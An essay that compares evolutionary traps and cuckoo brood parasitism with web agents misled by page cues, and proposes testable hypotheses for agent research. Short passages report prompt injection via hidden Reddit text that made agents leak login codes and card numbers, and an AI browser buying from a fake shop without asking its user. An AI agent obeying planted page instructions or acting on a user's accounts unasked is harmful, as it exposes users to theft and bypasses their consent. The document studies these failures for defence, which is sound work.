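# Evolutionary Traps, Brood Parasitism and Web Agents That Trust Page Cues

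## How animals and web agents use cues, and how cues mislead them

In behavioural biology, a cue is a perceptible feature that an animal uses to judge something it cannot observe directly, such as the safety of a nest site or the parentage of an egg. Cues sometimes mislead animals. In an evolutionary trap, environmental change makes an animal find a worse option at least as attractive as a better one. In brood parasitism, a bird such as a cuckoo lays its eggs in the nest of another species, the host, which raises the chicks. Many of these eggs look enough like the host's own that the host accepts them.

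Web agents are AI systems that read web pages and act on them for a user, for instance by clicking links, buying products or sending messages. Like animals, they rely on cues to judge things they cannot check directly. For example, an agent may judge a shop's honesty by its high rating and security badge, but a dishonest shop can display both. Biologists have several explanations for why misleading cues fool animals and continue to do so, and each suggests something researchers can test on web agents.

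### Why animals judge by cues

A female seed beetle lays her eggs on beans, and the larvae grow inside. She cannot observe how many will survive, but she can notice whether a bean already has eggs on it. Larvae in the same bean compete, so a bean with eggs on it is a poor place to lay more.

In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) measured how much an accurate cue helps beetles choose where to lay their eggs. They released beetles into a dish where a patch of clean beans lay beyond a stretch of beans carrying two to four eggs of a competing species. Shortly beforehand, some females had met five clean beans, an accurate cue to what the dish offered. Others had met five beans with more than ten eggs each, which made the dish look worse than it was, and a third group had met no beans. The females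 with the accurate cue found the clean patch sooner and laid a larger share of their eggs there. They also had the highest expected number of offspring, after accounting for how well larvae survive on each kind of bean.

Cue reliability is how well a cue predicts the outcome that matters, in the environment where the animal uses it. It can change while the cue stays the same. According to *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, for example, signs of how hard an individual will have to compete for mates as an adult tend to be more reliable in late adolescence than in early childhood. A cue that was reliable for an animal's ancestors may therefore predict little where the animal now lives.

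### What a web agent does on a page

A web agent consists of a large language model and a harness, the code that gives the model a view of the page and carries out its decisions. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the work as a loop in which the agent observes the current page, uses that observation and the user's task to choose a target and an action, acts, and observes the resulting page. The agent stops when it has finished the task, can make no further progress, or decides to stop.

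Agents differ in what they observe. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes those that read screenshots, those that read the page's markup (the code from which a browser builds the page) and those that read the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. Some agents combine a screenshot with text. The tree is much shorter than the markup. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a parcel's weight takes over 100 lines of markup but only a few lines of the tree. But on some pages the tree hides controls that matter.

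*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sets out what one text-based agent receives at each step:

- the user's instruction
- the agent's last action and any error message
- the address of the page
- a list of the visible elements it can click, each with a short identifier such as "a51"

To click a button, the agent names the button's identifier. An agent that works from screenshots picks a point on the screen instead.

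A page cue is anything on a web page that a web agent uses to make a decision, such as a product's rank in a list of results, its star rating, a badge, the label on a button, the wording of a notice, or the layout. Which cues reach the model depends on how the agent observes the page. An agent that reads only the accessibility tree receives each element's role and label, so it gets the words on a button but not the button's size or colour.

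Information about who wrote what also tends to disappear. Browsers track where content comes from and limit what it can do accordingly. But Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, points out that once a harness has turned a page into text, a third party's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text. Third parties appear on 92% of web pages. Iqbal also describes a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch on a site that imitated Walmart's. On some attempts, Comet entered the user's stored address and payment details and placed the order within seconds, without asking the user first.

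For an animal, the outcome that matters is fitness, its success in surviving and reproducing. The nearest counterpart for a web agent is the outcome its user wanted, though this comparison is an inference and a loose one. A beetle that chooses badly leaves fewer descendants, so selection works against bad judgement. When an agent buys from a fake shop, the user bears the loss, and the agent's behaviour improves only if someone notices the mistake and changes the agent.

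### Two errors and one threshold

A host must accept or reject an egg it inspects, just as a web agent must accept or reject an instruction it finds on a page. Either decision can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Own egg; harmless page content | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| Cuckoo's egg; hostile instruction | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

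False rejections and false acceptances have other names elsewhere. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on birds' eggs, uses the statistical terms Type I error for a false rejection and Type II error for a false acceptance. In signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding on uncertain evidence, a false rejection is a false alarm and a false acceptance is a missed detection.

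Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, use that theory to separate two things that are easy to run together. One is discrimination, how well an animal can tell the two cases apart. The other is bias, how readily it responds to evidence of a given strength. In their model, the strength of the evidence for danger varies along a bell curve. The curve centres on 0 when there is no danger and on a higher value, *y*, when there is. The animal responds whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, *t*. Applied to eggs, with Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, this gives:

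- false rejections = 1 − Φ(*t*)
- false acceptances = Φ(*t* − *y*)

As a made-up example, suppose *y* is 2. A host that rejects eggs when the evidence exceeds 1, halfway between the curves, throws out about 16% of its own eggs and keeps about 16% of foreign ones. A stricter host, which rejects on weaker evidence, might lower the threshold to 0.5. It then keeps only about 7% of foreign eggs but throws out 31% of its own. Because the curves overlap, moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Better discrimination increases the distance between the curves, which can reduce both errors. With *y* at 3 and the threshold again halfway, both fall to about 7%.

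The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the danger is. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, considers a cockroach that flees from gusts of air, which may come from a striking toad. Suppose it misses 10% of predators and flees on 5% of the occasions when there is none. If a predator is present one time in a hundred, more than four in five of its escapes are false alarms. If a predator is present half the time, only about one in twenty escapes is a false alarm, even though the cockroach's senses are no better. By the same arithmetic, a filter for hostile web content that performs well on a test set in which half the examples are attacks could raise mostly false alarms on the ordinary web, if hostile pages there are rare.

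### Accident and deception

Most water insects find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Asphalt, solar panels and dark glass can polarise light more strongly than water does, and the insects prefer to lay their eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die. *Trojan Females and Judas Goats* (Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing, 2017) uses this as an example of an evolutionary trap. Nobody made these surfaces to fool insects, and an evolutionary trap, as the paper defines it, has no sender. In deception, a sender passes misinformation to a receiver, and mimicry is one way of doing so.

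People can also set a trap on purpose to deceive animals, as anglers do with lures. In the Galápagos Islands, conservation workers fitted captured female goats with radio collars and released them. These "Judas goats" sought out the last wild goats, and hunters followed the radio signal to the herd.

Robertson and colleagues call deception intentional, "although not necessarily consciously" so, which is an awkward way to describe a cuckoo's behavior. In *The Evolutionary Importance of Cues in Protective Mimicry*, de Solan and Aubier (2019) object that distinguishing intended from unintended receivers makes little sense in evolutionary biology, and they classify traits by the selection that shaped them. Under this approach, mimicry is resemblance that evolved because it deceives the perceiver, so the cuckoo doesn't need to intend to deceive. On the web, the sender is usually a person or a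 company, so intention has its everyday meaning.

Misleading web content can be placed along the same line, although this is an inference from the biology. The accidental end includes ordinary misleading pages, such as one that still shows last month's price or a rating buyers gave an earlier version of the product.

Deceptive design, also known as dark patterns, is page layout or wording that steers visitors towards choices against their interests. *SusBench* (2025) mentions countdown timers and low-stock messages, which an earlier study found to increase purchases, especially among older consumers. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tests agents on five broad kinds of design: obstruction, sneaking, interface interference, forced action and social engineering. These designs have a sender, but most were made to influence people, so an agent that falls for one is caught in a trap meant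 for humans. Even so, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that such designs steered leading agents to the bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people.

Prompt injection targets the AI system itself. An attacker places text in content that the system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Iqbal cites hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments that led agents to leak their users' one-time login codes and credit card numbers. The attacker doesn't need a convincing fake shop, because the model receives the instructions along with everything else on the page. The agent may then carry them out with the user's logins and permissions.

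An agent cannot tell from a cue's wording alone whether the cue is accurate. The notice "only 2 left" reads the same whether it is true, out of date, or a lie that the shop shows to everyone.

### One cue or several

The cockroach in Autzen's example comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), where it illustrates what Sterelny calls a detection system, in which one cue sets off one response. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains that detection systems take few resources to build and run but are easy to exploit. Fireflies find mates by flying towards the flash pattern of their own species, so predators can lure and eat them by producing the same pattern. Ants attack intruders that lack the colony's chemical signals, so a parasitic beetle gets in by copying those signals. It also copies the gestures that make ants hand over food.

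Whether one cue is enough depends on the environment. In what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, cues correspond simply and reliably to the things that matter, and a detection system works well. In a translucent environment, the correspondence is messy. An environment is hostile when other living things make the correspondence messy because they gain by misleading.

An animal in a translucent or hostile environment may do better by combining several cues, which Sterelny calls robust tracking. Reed warblers, a common host of cuckoos, judge an egg by its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. Selection favours robust tracking only where its benefits outweigh its disadvantages. Spurrett doubts that any real animal is a pure detection system, but treats the idea as a useful idealisation.

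An agent that always buys the top search result would be close to a detection system, and one that also compares the price, the seller's address and reviews on other sites would be closer to the warbler. Whether the cues are independent probably matters more than how many there are. A warbler that has seen a cuckoo still has that cue even if the cuckoo's egg matches its own in colour. On a fake shop's page, the same person writes the rating, the badge and the customer reviews, so together they are worth little more than a single cue.

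### From biology to hypotheses about software

Computer security research has used such comparisons before. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) compared biological arms races and mimicry to attacks on networks, and suggested that attacks which flood a service with traffic resemble members of a species, with tactics that vary as traits do. Such comparisons can provide a hypothesis and a mechanism to look for. If stricter hosts throw out more of their own eggs, researchers have reason to measure how much harmless content a well-defended agent refuses. But evidence about web agents has to come from testing them, because the two cases differ greatly. Attackers plan, and a developer can change every copy of an agent in a day, while a population of warblers needs generations to change.

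Biologists offer four explanations for why deception works and persists in animals, and more than one may be true of the same species.

- Cues fail because the environment has changed: Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, argue that animals go on responding to formerly reliable cues after sudden human changes have cut the link between the cue and a good outcome.
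- Victims are deceived because their defences lag behind: host and parasite each evolve in response to the other, and a host may not yet have evolved an answer to the parasite's latest mimicry.
- Some deception is accepted because rejecting it costs more: according to Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, a host at low risk of parasitism may keep an egg that it has already recognised as foreign, if removing the egg is risky enough.
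- Better marks of identity can reduce both kinds of error: Dixit and colleagues found that the zitting cisticola, an African warbler whose eggs come in a few sharply distinct types, made fewer false acceptances and fewer false rejections than three other hosts in the same area.

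## The view that cues fail because the environment has changed

Sea turtle hatchlings leave their nests at night and head for the light of the open horizon. On an undeveloped beach, that light is over the water. Where lit buildings stand behind the beach, many hatchlings crawl inland instead, and few of those survive. They follow the same rule as their ancestors, but the light no longer shows where the sea is.

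Schlaepfer and colleagues stress how suddenly people make such changes, because a population can die out if it falls below a critical size before it adapts. When the mistake is a poor choice of habitat, they call it an ecological trap. The wider term "evolutionary trap" covers any decision an animal bases on a cue, including what to eat and whom to mate with. In a photograph from National Geographic (2013), for instance, a Cuban tree frog tries to eat a Christmas light.

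### Three ways a trap forms

In *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, Robertson and Hutto (2006) distinguish three ways a trap can form and illustrate them with imaginary animals that judge a habitat by its vegetation.

- The cue becomes more attractive while the option stays as poor as before. People plant shrubs in a poor habitat, and an animal that looks for dense shrubs settles there.
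- The option becomes worse while the cue stays the same. Foresters spray a wood to kill insects, and an insect-eating bird that looks for fresh green leaves settles there and finds little food.
- Both happen at once. The spray kills the insects and also makes the leaves glisten, so that they look fresher than normal.

Asphalt that attracts water insects is a real example of a poor option with an attractive cue. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, watched six mayfly species beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Females laid eggs on a dry road a few metres from the water, and all the eggs died. One female's packet can hold 6,000 to 9,000 eggs.

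To find out what attracted the insects, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted the mayflies that landed on a small square of each. In 14 half-minute counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. In a later test with another species, matt black cloth attracted almost none. Neither shine nor a dark colour was enough alone. The black plastic strongly reflected horizontally polarised light, as water does. The road also attracted mayflies because it was warm and open to the sky, while trees shaded most of the creek.

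For bark beetles, the cue stayed the same but the outcome became worse. Loggers store timber and logging residue where they cut it, and endangered bark beetles feed and lay eggs in the piles. The wood later goes to a sawmill, where the offspring die. A pile due for collection gives a beetle the same cues as wood that will stay where it is.

Trees planted in the Negev Desert had a similar effect on a critically endangered lizard. They gave shrikes, which prey on the lizards, somewhere to perch. The lizards' choice of habitat did not depend on trees, so they kept settling in the planted areas, and one of the two remaining populations died out. *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013) lists restoration projects as the third most common human cause of traps.

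Adding forest edge can strengthen a cue that birds use to choose nest sites while making those sites worse for raising young. Indigo buntings, which are small songbirds, like to nest near edges, which used to result from natural disturbance and had relatively few predators. Robertson and Hutto describe an experiment in which Weldon and Haddad cut clearings of different shapes. Clearings with more edge attracted older males, which were also more likely to return the next year. But birds in those clearings raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted nest predators.

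### Equal-preference and severe traps

Robertson and Hutto call a trap "equal-preference" if the animal likes the worse option as much as the better one, and "severe" if it likes the worse option more. Chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland bird, were in an equal-preference trap. They arrived no later in fields of a non-native plant than in native vegetation, but in the non-native fields more of their nests failed and their chicks grew more slowly. The mayflies and buntings were in severe traps, which should do more damage to a population because they draw animals away from good habitat.

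How a trap forms affects how severe it is. If an option deteriorates but its cues stay the same, animals cannot tell it from an unspoiled one, so the trap is equal-preference. Strengthening a poor option's cue can also produce an equal-preference trap if the option then looks as good as the better one, or a more severe trap if it looks more attractive.

In 2017, Robertson and colleagues combined results from 27 papers and estimated that traps reduced animals' survival or reproduction by an average of 1.3 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.7). Traps that formed only because a cue became more attractive were significantly more harmful than the others. Severe traps also did more harm on average than equal-preference traps, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the evidence that a stronger preference does more harm is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

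### Supernormal stimuli

A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that attracts an animal more than the natural one does. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes experiments in which Baerends and Drent made model eggs for herring gulls. The gulls preferred a slightly larger, more finely speckled model to one of their own eggs. Davies points out that cuckoo eggs also tend to be larger and more finely speckled than their hosts' eggs, so a perfect copy may not always be the best egg for a cuckoo to lay.

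One plausible explanation is that selection did not favour an upper limit on a rule such as "the larger, the better" because the rule works well as long as every egg a gull meets is a gull's egg. The strongly polarised light from asphalt may attract mayflies for a similar reason.

Male giant jewel beetles judge potential mates by size, colour and texture. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, recount how males mobbed discarded brown beer bottles, which had bumps around the base like those on a female beetle, and ignored fertile females nearby. Size seems to have been the main attraction, because the bottles were much larger than a female. But green bottles did not attract the males, so size and texture had no effect without the right colour. Robertson and colleagues infer that every cue must reach some minimum before the beetle responds. The trap ended when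 the manufacturer removed the bumps. The males went back to mating with females, although the beetles themselves had not changed.

### How to show that a trap exists

An animal in a poor habitat is not necessarily in a trap. Stronger rivals may have driven it there, or it may have nothing better within reach. To demonstrate a trap, researchers have to show two things:

- the animals like the worse option at least as much as a better one that is available to them
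- the animals that choose it survive or reproduce less well

Preference is harder to establish. Many researchers have inferred it from crowding, but a habitat can be crowded because dominant animals keep the others out of the best places. Robertson and Hutto recommend better signs, such as which habitat migrating birds fill first, where dominant animals hold territories, and what animals choose in an experiment. They reviewed 45 papers that biologists had presented or cited as evidence of ecological traps. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference, and only five passed the whole test. In one of the eight, goldeneye ducks clearly preferred certain nest sites but did no worse in them, so there was no trap.

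Robertson and Blumstein later searched a much larger literature. Of 594 papers, 43 met the test and concerned species whose extinction risk the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) had assessed. Those 43 covered 100 species. The 594 included every paper that cited, or was cited by, any of three core works on traps, so many were probably not designed to test for one.

According to the review, 53% of the species in traps were threatened, compared with 12% of birds, 20% of mammals and 41% of amphibians overall. Traps may be endangering these species, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that scientists may also study rare species more closely and so find more traps among them. The review documents traps in many kinds of animals, but it cannot show how common they are.

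### When animals escape by learning

Animals can sometimes learn to avoid a trap. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) sets out when they cannot:

- The mistake kills the animal, or the animal makes the choice only once in its life.
- The outcome comes too late. A frog that lays eggs in a pond and leaves never finds out that the pond dried up.
- The option has always varied from one occasion to the next but been good on average, so a run of bad results looks like bad luck.

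Even an animal that learns from its mistakes may end up in the same kind of trap again. Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy...*, followed red-necked grebes on fish ponds in eastern Poland. Some ponds held fish that suited the adults in spring but were too large for the chicks to eat later, and many broods died. Grebes that had nested on these ponds moved in 33 of 40 cases, 25 times to a pond that had been good the year before. But fish farmers often changed the stock between years, so a pond that had been good could have become a trap by the time the grebes nested there.

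### When populations escape by evolving

If individuals cannot learn, the population may still evolve a different preference. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, simulated this for migratory birds. Each bird has an inherited preference, *g*, which is the chance that it would choose the best habitat if both habitats were equally available. If the best habitat makes up a share *A* of what is available, the bird settles there with probability:

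*Ag* / (*Ag* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *g*))

A bird with a preference of 0.8 settles in the best habitat 80% of the time when that habitat makes up half of the total, but only 50% of the time when it makes up a fifth. Offspring inherit their parent's preference with a random error.

Fletcher and colleagues track the average preference with the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change:

*w̄* Δ*ḡ* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *gᵢ*) + E(*wᵢ* Δ*gᵢ*)

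On the left, Δ*ḡ* is the change in average preference and *w̄* is average fitness. The covariance on the right measures whether birds with a stronger preference leave more descendants. The last term measures how much offspring differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. Suppose the best habitat becomes the worst. Birds that strongly prefer it now leave fewer descendants, so the covariance becomes negative and the average preference falls. But if every bird has the same preference, the covariance is zero and selection cannot change the average.

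Fletcher and colleagues ran the simulation for 20 years, introduced a trap, and ran it for another 100. In one version, the best habitat deteriorated until the birds there could no longer replace themselves. In the other, land that the birds had not used before turned into equally poor habitat that looked like the best. Populations died out more often when existing habitat deteriorated, partly because this version left no habitat of the best quality. When the researchers made the two landscapes equally good on average, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

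These results can be reconciled with the finding that traps do the most harm when only the cue has become more attractive. That finding concerns losses to individual animals in real traps of differing quality, whereas the simulation followed whole populations and made the trap habitat equally poor in both versions.

The fate of a simulated population depended most on the strength of the initial preference and the size of the errors in inheritance. Moderate errors helped populations escape by keeping the birds different from one another.

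Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, used selective breeding to try to change which plant spider mites, which are tiny plant pests, prefer. They gave the mites 24 hours to choose between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf. In some populations they bred only from mites that chose tomato, in others only from mites that chose cucumber, and in a third group they alternated between the two. After ten generations, the mites in all three groups still tended to choose cucumber.

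Meanwhile, cucumber had become the worse choice. The mites had reproduced about equally well on both plants at the start, but the researchers raised every generation on tomato, and by the end the mites reproduced better on tomato. The plants had stayed the same, and the trap formed because the mites had changed. Mortier and Bonte suspect that the mites' preferences varied too little for selection to act on, which would fit the Price equation. The experiment used one laboratory population and lasted ten generations, so it shows that a preference can fail to evolve under strong selection, but not how often this happens.

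Some wild populations escape evolutionary traps. Over 70 years, red-legged frogs evolved to avoid bullfrogs, an introduced competitor. A North American butterfly still prefers to lay its eggs on garlic mustard, an invasive plant, but its caterpillars came to grow better on the plant where it was more common than native food plants, which made the preference less harmful.

### Remedies

People can also remove a trap or make it less harmful. Robertson and Blumstein group the options by whether they weaken the cue, improve the outcome, block access or improve the alternatives.

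| Remedy | Trap | Intervention and result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the cue | Water insects lay eggs on solar panels | A white grid on the panels removed almost all the attraction for three insect families |
| Improve the outcome | African penguins feed in areas where overfishing has left few fish | Limited fishing closures raised population growth by up to 1% a year |
| Block access | Bark beetles lay eggs in timber piles | Moving the wood to central stores, away from the beetles, should raise reproductive success by 5% to 23% |
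| Improve the alternatives | Street lights on bridges draw insects from the river to the road | Lamps at the base of the bridge keep the insects near the water |

Florida has weakened the cue that misleads turtle hatchlings. More than 80 coastal municipalities have adopted recommendations to point lights downwards and use longer-wavelength lamps, whose light turtles cannot see. Counts of green turtle nests have risen a hundredfold, though other conservation work contributed.

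To weaken a cue, people have to identify it, which is difficult when they cannot perceive it. A person looking at a solar panel does not see the polarised light that attracts insects. People also cannot always remove the cause of a trap. For introduced species that they cannot realistically eradicate, Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005), in *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, propose helping native species live alongside them.

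### Three predictions about web agents

Biologists developed this theory for animals, and the three predictions that follow are inferences from it.

If the theory extends to web agents, a cue that has lost its meaning will lead them to choose worse options even on pages with no attacker. For example, an agent may keep choosing products with a "bestseller" badge on a site that stopped updating its badges a year ago. Under the two-part test, this is a trap only if the page offers a better product for the user and the agent chooses the worse one at least as often. Researchers should also move the badge to another product to see whether the agent's choice follows it. Agents may have little chance to learn from such mistakes, because many finish the task before the product arrives, much as the frog leaves the pond before it dries up.

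The gull experiments suggest that exaggerated cues will attract agents more strongly than normal ones. An agent that prefers a product with 500 reviews to one with 50 may be even more attracted to one with 500,000, although no genuine product of that kind has so many. But the green beer bottles suggest that an exaggerated cue may have no effect if another cue the agent expects is missing. The prediction would be wrong if the attraction levelled off beyond the normal range, or if agents began to avoid products with exaggerated cues.

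Changing the page can work as well as changing the agent, just as a new bottle design ended the trap for jewel beetles. A shop could remove out-of-date badges, show the date of each rating, or make the better option easier to find. Researchers could test whether each of these changes prevents as many bad choices as retraining the agent or warning it about the cue. Page changes are most likely where the trap is accidental, as it was with the bottles, because a seller who profits from a misleading badge has a reason to keep it.

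## The view that victims are deceived because their defences lag behind

Asphalt would not change if mayflies evolved to avoid it, but when hosts evolve to reject cuckoo eggs, selection favours cuckoos whose eggs are harder to tell from the host's own. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, call this an arms race, in which an adaptation in one lineage changes the selection on another, which evolves a counter-adaptation, and so on. On this view, a deceived host has not yet evolved a defence against the parasite's latest adaptation, or has barely begun to evolve defences at all.

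One side may stay ahead because selection acts on it more strongly. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle, because a rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner. A cuckoo that fools no host leaves no offspring, but most hosts never meet a cuckoo. Davies reports that cuckoos parasitise about 6% of reed warbler nests in Britain.

### How a cuckoo parasitises a nest

A female common cuckoo lays about eight eggs in a season. She visits a nest in the late afternoon, during the host's laying period. She removes one of the host's eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in under ten seconds.

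The cuckoo's egg needs a day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, by which time it may weigh six times as much as they do.

Each female common cuckoo tends to lay in the nests of one host species, and her eggs resemble that host's eggs to varying degrees. Biologists call the strains that specialise on different hosts gentes. Common cuckoos in Europe lay at least 15 distinct types of egg.

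### Experiments with model eggs

Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested whether the cuckoo's habits help it get past the host's defences. They put model cuckoo eggs into reed warbler nests and varied the eggs, when they added them and what the warblers saw.

| What the cuckoo does | What happened when the researchers did otherwise |
|---|---|
| Lays an egg like the host's | Warblers rejected eggs unlike their own more often than matching ones |
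| Waits until the host has begun to lay | Warblers rejected every matching egg that appeared before their own first egg |
| Lays in the afternoon | Warblers rejected more matching eggs that appeared at dawn, when they lay their own |
| Leaves within ten seconds | Warblers rejected more matching eggs if they had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest |

Cuckoo eggs also match host eggs best where hosts are most discriminating. Most European hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that use them lay eggs that match reasonably well. The dunnock, a songbird, doesn't reject unlike eggs. Its own eggs are plain turquoise, while the cuckoos that specialise on it lay pale brown eggs with dense spots.

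Hosts have adapted to cuckoos too. Some songbirds are unsuitable hosts because they nest in holes a cuckoo cannot enter or feed their chicks seeds, which do not suit a young cuckoo. These species reject few or no odd eggs and show little aggression towards a stuffed cuckoo. Egg rejection is therefore not just a general habit of small birds. Reed warblers attack cuckoos near the nest but mob hawks from a safe distance. They stop attacking cuckoos once their own young have left the nest, when cuckoos are no longer a threat.

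Cuckoos might also have evolved matching eggs to hide them from other cuckoos. Two females sometimes lay in the same nest, where only one chick can survive, so the second female would gain by finding and removing the first one's egg. At Davies and Brooke's study site, though, a second cuckoo visited only 14% of parasitised reed warbler nests, while the warblers rejected non-matching eggs at 69% of nests. Selection by hosts is probably much stronger there than selection by other cuckoos.

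The pattern may be different in Australia, where Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo lays eggs that closely match its hosts' eggs, but researchers found no sign that hosts reject eggs that do not match. A close match alone therefore does not prove an arms race with the host, and researchers also have to test how hosts respond.

### The stages of an arms race

Davies sets out the likely sequence:

1. Hosts accept any egg, and the cuckoo's egg looks nothing like theirs.
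2. Parasitism favours hosts that reject odd eggs, and rejection spreads.
3. Rejection favours cuckoos with matching eggs, and mimicry evolves.
4. Hosts settle for accepting the matching eggs, if rejecting them costs too much, or cuckoos turn to a new host and the sequence starts again.

Once several host species reject odd eggs, a cuckoo can succeed only with hosts whose eggs resemble its own. This would explain why cuckoos have split into specialised strains. Lanyon inferred the opposite, that specialists become generalists, from a family tree of the cowbirds, a group of American brood parasites. The cowbird species with the fewest hosts belonged to the oldest lineages. Davies replies that the number of hosts a species uses can easily change, and that the older species may have had more time to specialise.

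Egg colour can be evidence that a cuckoo has switched hosts. In China, the large hawk-cuckoo lays white or pale blue eggs. It parasitises both the white-browed laughingthrush, whose eggs are also white or pale blue, and the Chinese babax, whose eggs are deep blue. Liu and Yang (2025), in *Host Exploitation by Cuckoos in China*, infer from this that the laughingthrush is the original host and the babax a newer one. They also found that about 73% of the host species recorded in China and neighbouring regions are parasitised by only one species of cuckoo. Cuckoos may have moved away from hosts that became too well defended, though they may also be avoiding competition with one another.

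Many birds that cuckoos do not now parasitise still reject odd eggs. According to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*, the biologist Manuel Soler takes this as a sign that cuckoos once parasitised these species and later abandoned them. He suspects that arms races often end when the parasite switches hosts or one side dies out.

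### Evidence that defences lag

The dunnock accepts cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own, even though British cuckoos parasitise it about as often as they do hosts that reject foreign eggs. Many cowbird hosts are equally tolerant. Davies compiled tests in which researchers gave birds non-matching eggs, and he classed a species as an acceptor if it rejected no more than about a quarter of the eggs. By this measure, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts were acceptors, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts.

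Cowbird hosts may accept more because many are new to parasitism. Over the past two hundred years, the brown-headed cowbird has spread through North America as people cleared forests for farmland. Stephen Rothstein calculated that many of its hosts would do better to reject its eggs, even after allowing for the likely costs. He suggested that these species lack the genetic variation needed to evolve rejection. A lack of variation may also explain why the spider mites kept their preference for cucumber. Davies and Brooke add that selection works slowly where parasitism is rare.

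Rothstein also argued that once rejection appears in a heavily parasitised species, it spreads quickly. If so, few species should reject at an intermediate rate. Only 5 of the 51 cowbird hosts did, compared with 17 of the 58 cuckoo hosts, which tend to suffer less parasitism.

Movement between populations can also hold back a defence. Bramblings, which are northern finches, rarely return to the same place to breed. Researchers marked 1,945 breeding adults in Finnish and Swedish Lapland and later caught 11 of them at the same site. In Finnish Lapland, 39% of marked chaffinches, a related species, returned the following year. Vikan, Fossøy and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching*, argue that bramblings arriving from places without cuckoos cancel out any local adaptation. As they predicted, chaffinch eggs fall more clearly into two colour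 groups than brambling eggs do, which makes them harder for one type of cuckoo egg to match.

The strongest evidence for lag comes from a comparison of old and new cowbird hosts. Cowbirds prefer open country and rarely go deep into forest, so birds of grassland and scrub have lived with them for a long time, while many forest birds met them only after people broke up the forest. A host can defend itself by deserting a parasitised nest, after which it can start a new one. Hosoi and Rothstein (2000), in *Nest desertion and cowbird parasitism*, compared desertion rates in 60 populations of 35 species. Open-country species deserted significantly more often than forest species. Among open-country species, those that lose most from parasitism also deserted most, but forest species showed no such pattern. We would expect this from lag, because only the old hosts have had time to evolve a response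 in proportion to the harm.

However, desertion is a cruder defence than picking out the foreign egg. Nearly all these hosts lay eggs that are easy to tell from a cowbird's, yet few species, if any, desert because of the egg. Hosoi and Rothstein suggest that deserting hosts may be reacting to the adult cowbird.

*Experiments and observations of prothonotary warblers* describes a host with a very limited defence. The warblers deserted 56% of 151 nests in which a cowbird laid before they did, but only about 6% of 560 nests in which it laid after they had started. When researchers added a cowbird egg, a warbler egg or a die before laying began, the birds deserted 60% to 70% of the nests. None of these objects caused desertion when added after laying had begun. The warblers evidently react to any object that appears before they start laying, so a cowbird can avoid the reaction by arriving a little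 later.

### Evolution or individual flexibility

Some hosts have changed their behaviour within two decades. Over nine years in Spain, the share of magpie nests parasitised by great spotted cuckoos rose from 40% to 60%, and the magpies' rejection of non-matching eggs rose by 28%. In Japan, azure-winged magpies were rejecting eggs less than 20 years after common cuckoos began to parasitise them.

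These changes may be too fast for evolution. Feeney and colleagues report that biologists consider 20 years too short for genetic change in the Japanese magpies and have proposed learning instead. Individual birds can also adjust to the current risk. At one English site, reed warblers came to reject fewer eggs within about a decade as cuckoos grew scarcer. This objection applies less to the comparison of old and new cowbird hosts, because Hosoi and Rothstein found that differences in the current parasitism rate could not explain their result.

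Davies suggests a more decisive test using the cuckoo's strains. The strains that differ least genetically should be the youngest. If host defences lag behind, these strains should have the least discriminating hosts and the poorest egg mimicry.

### How quickly eggs change

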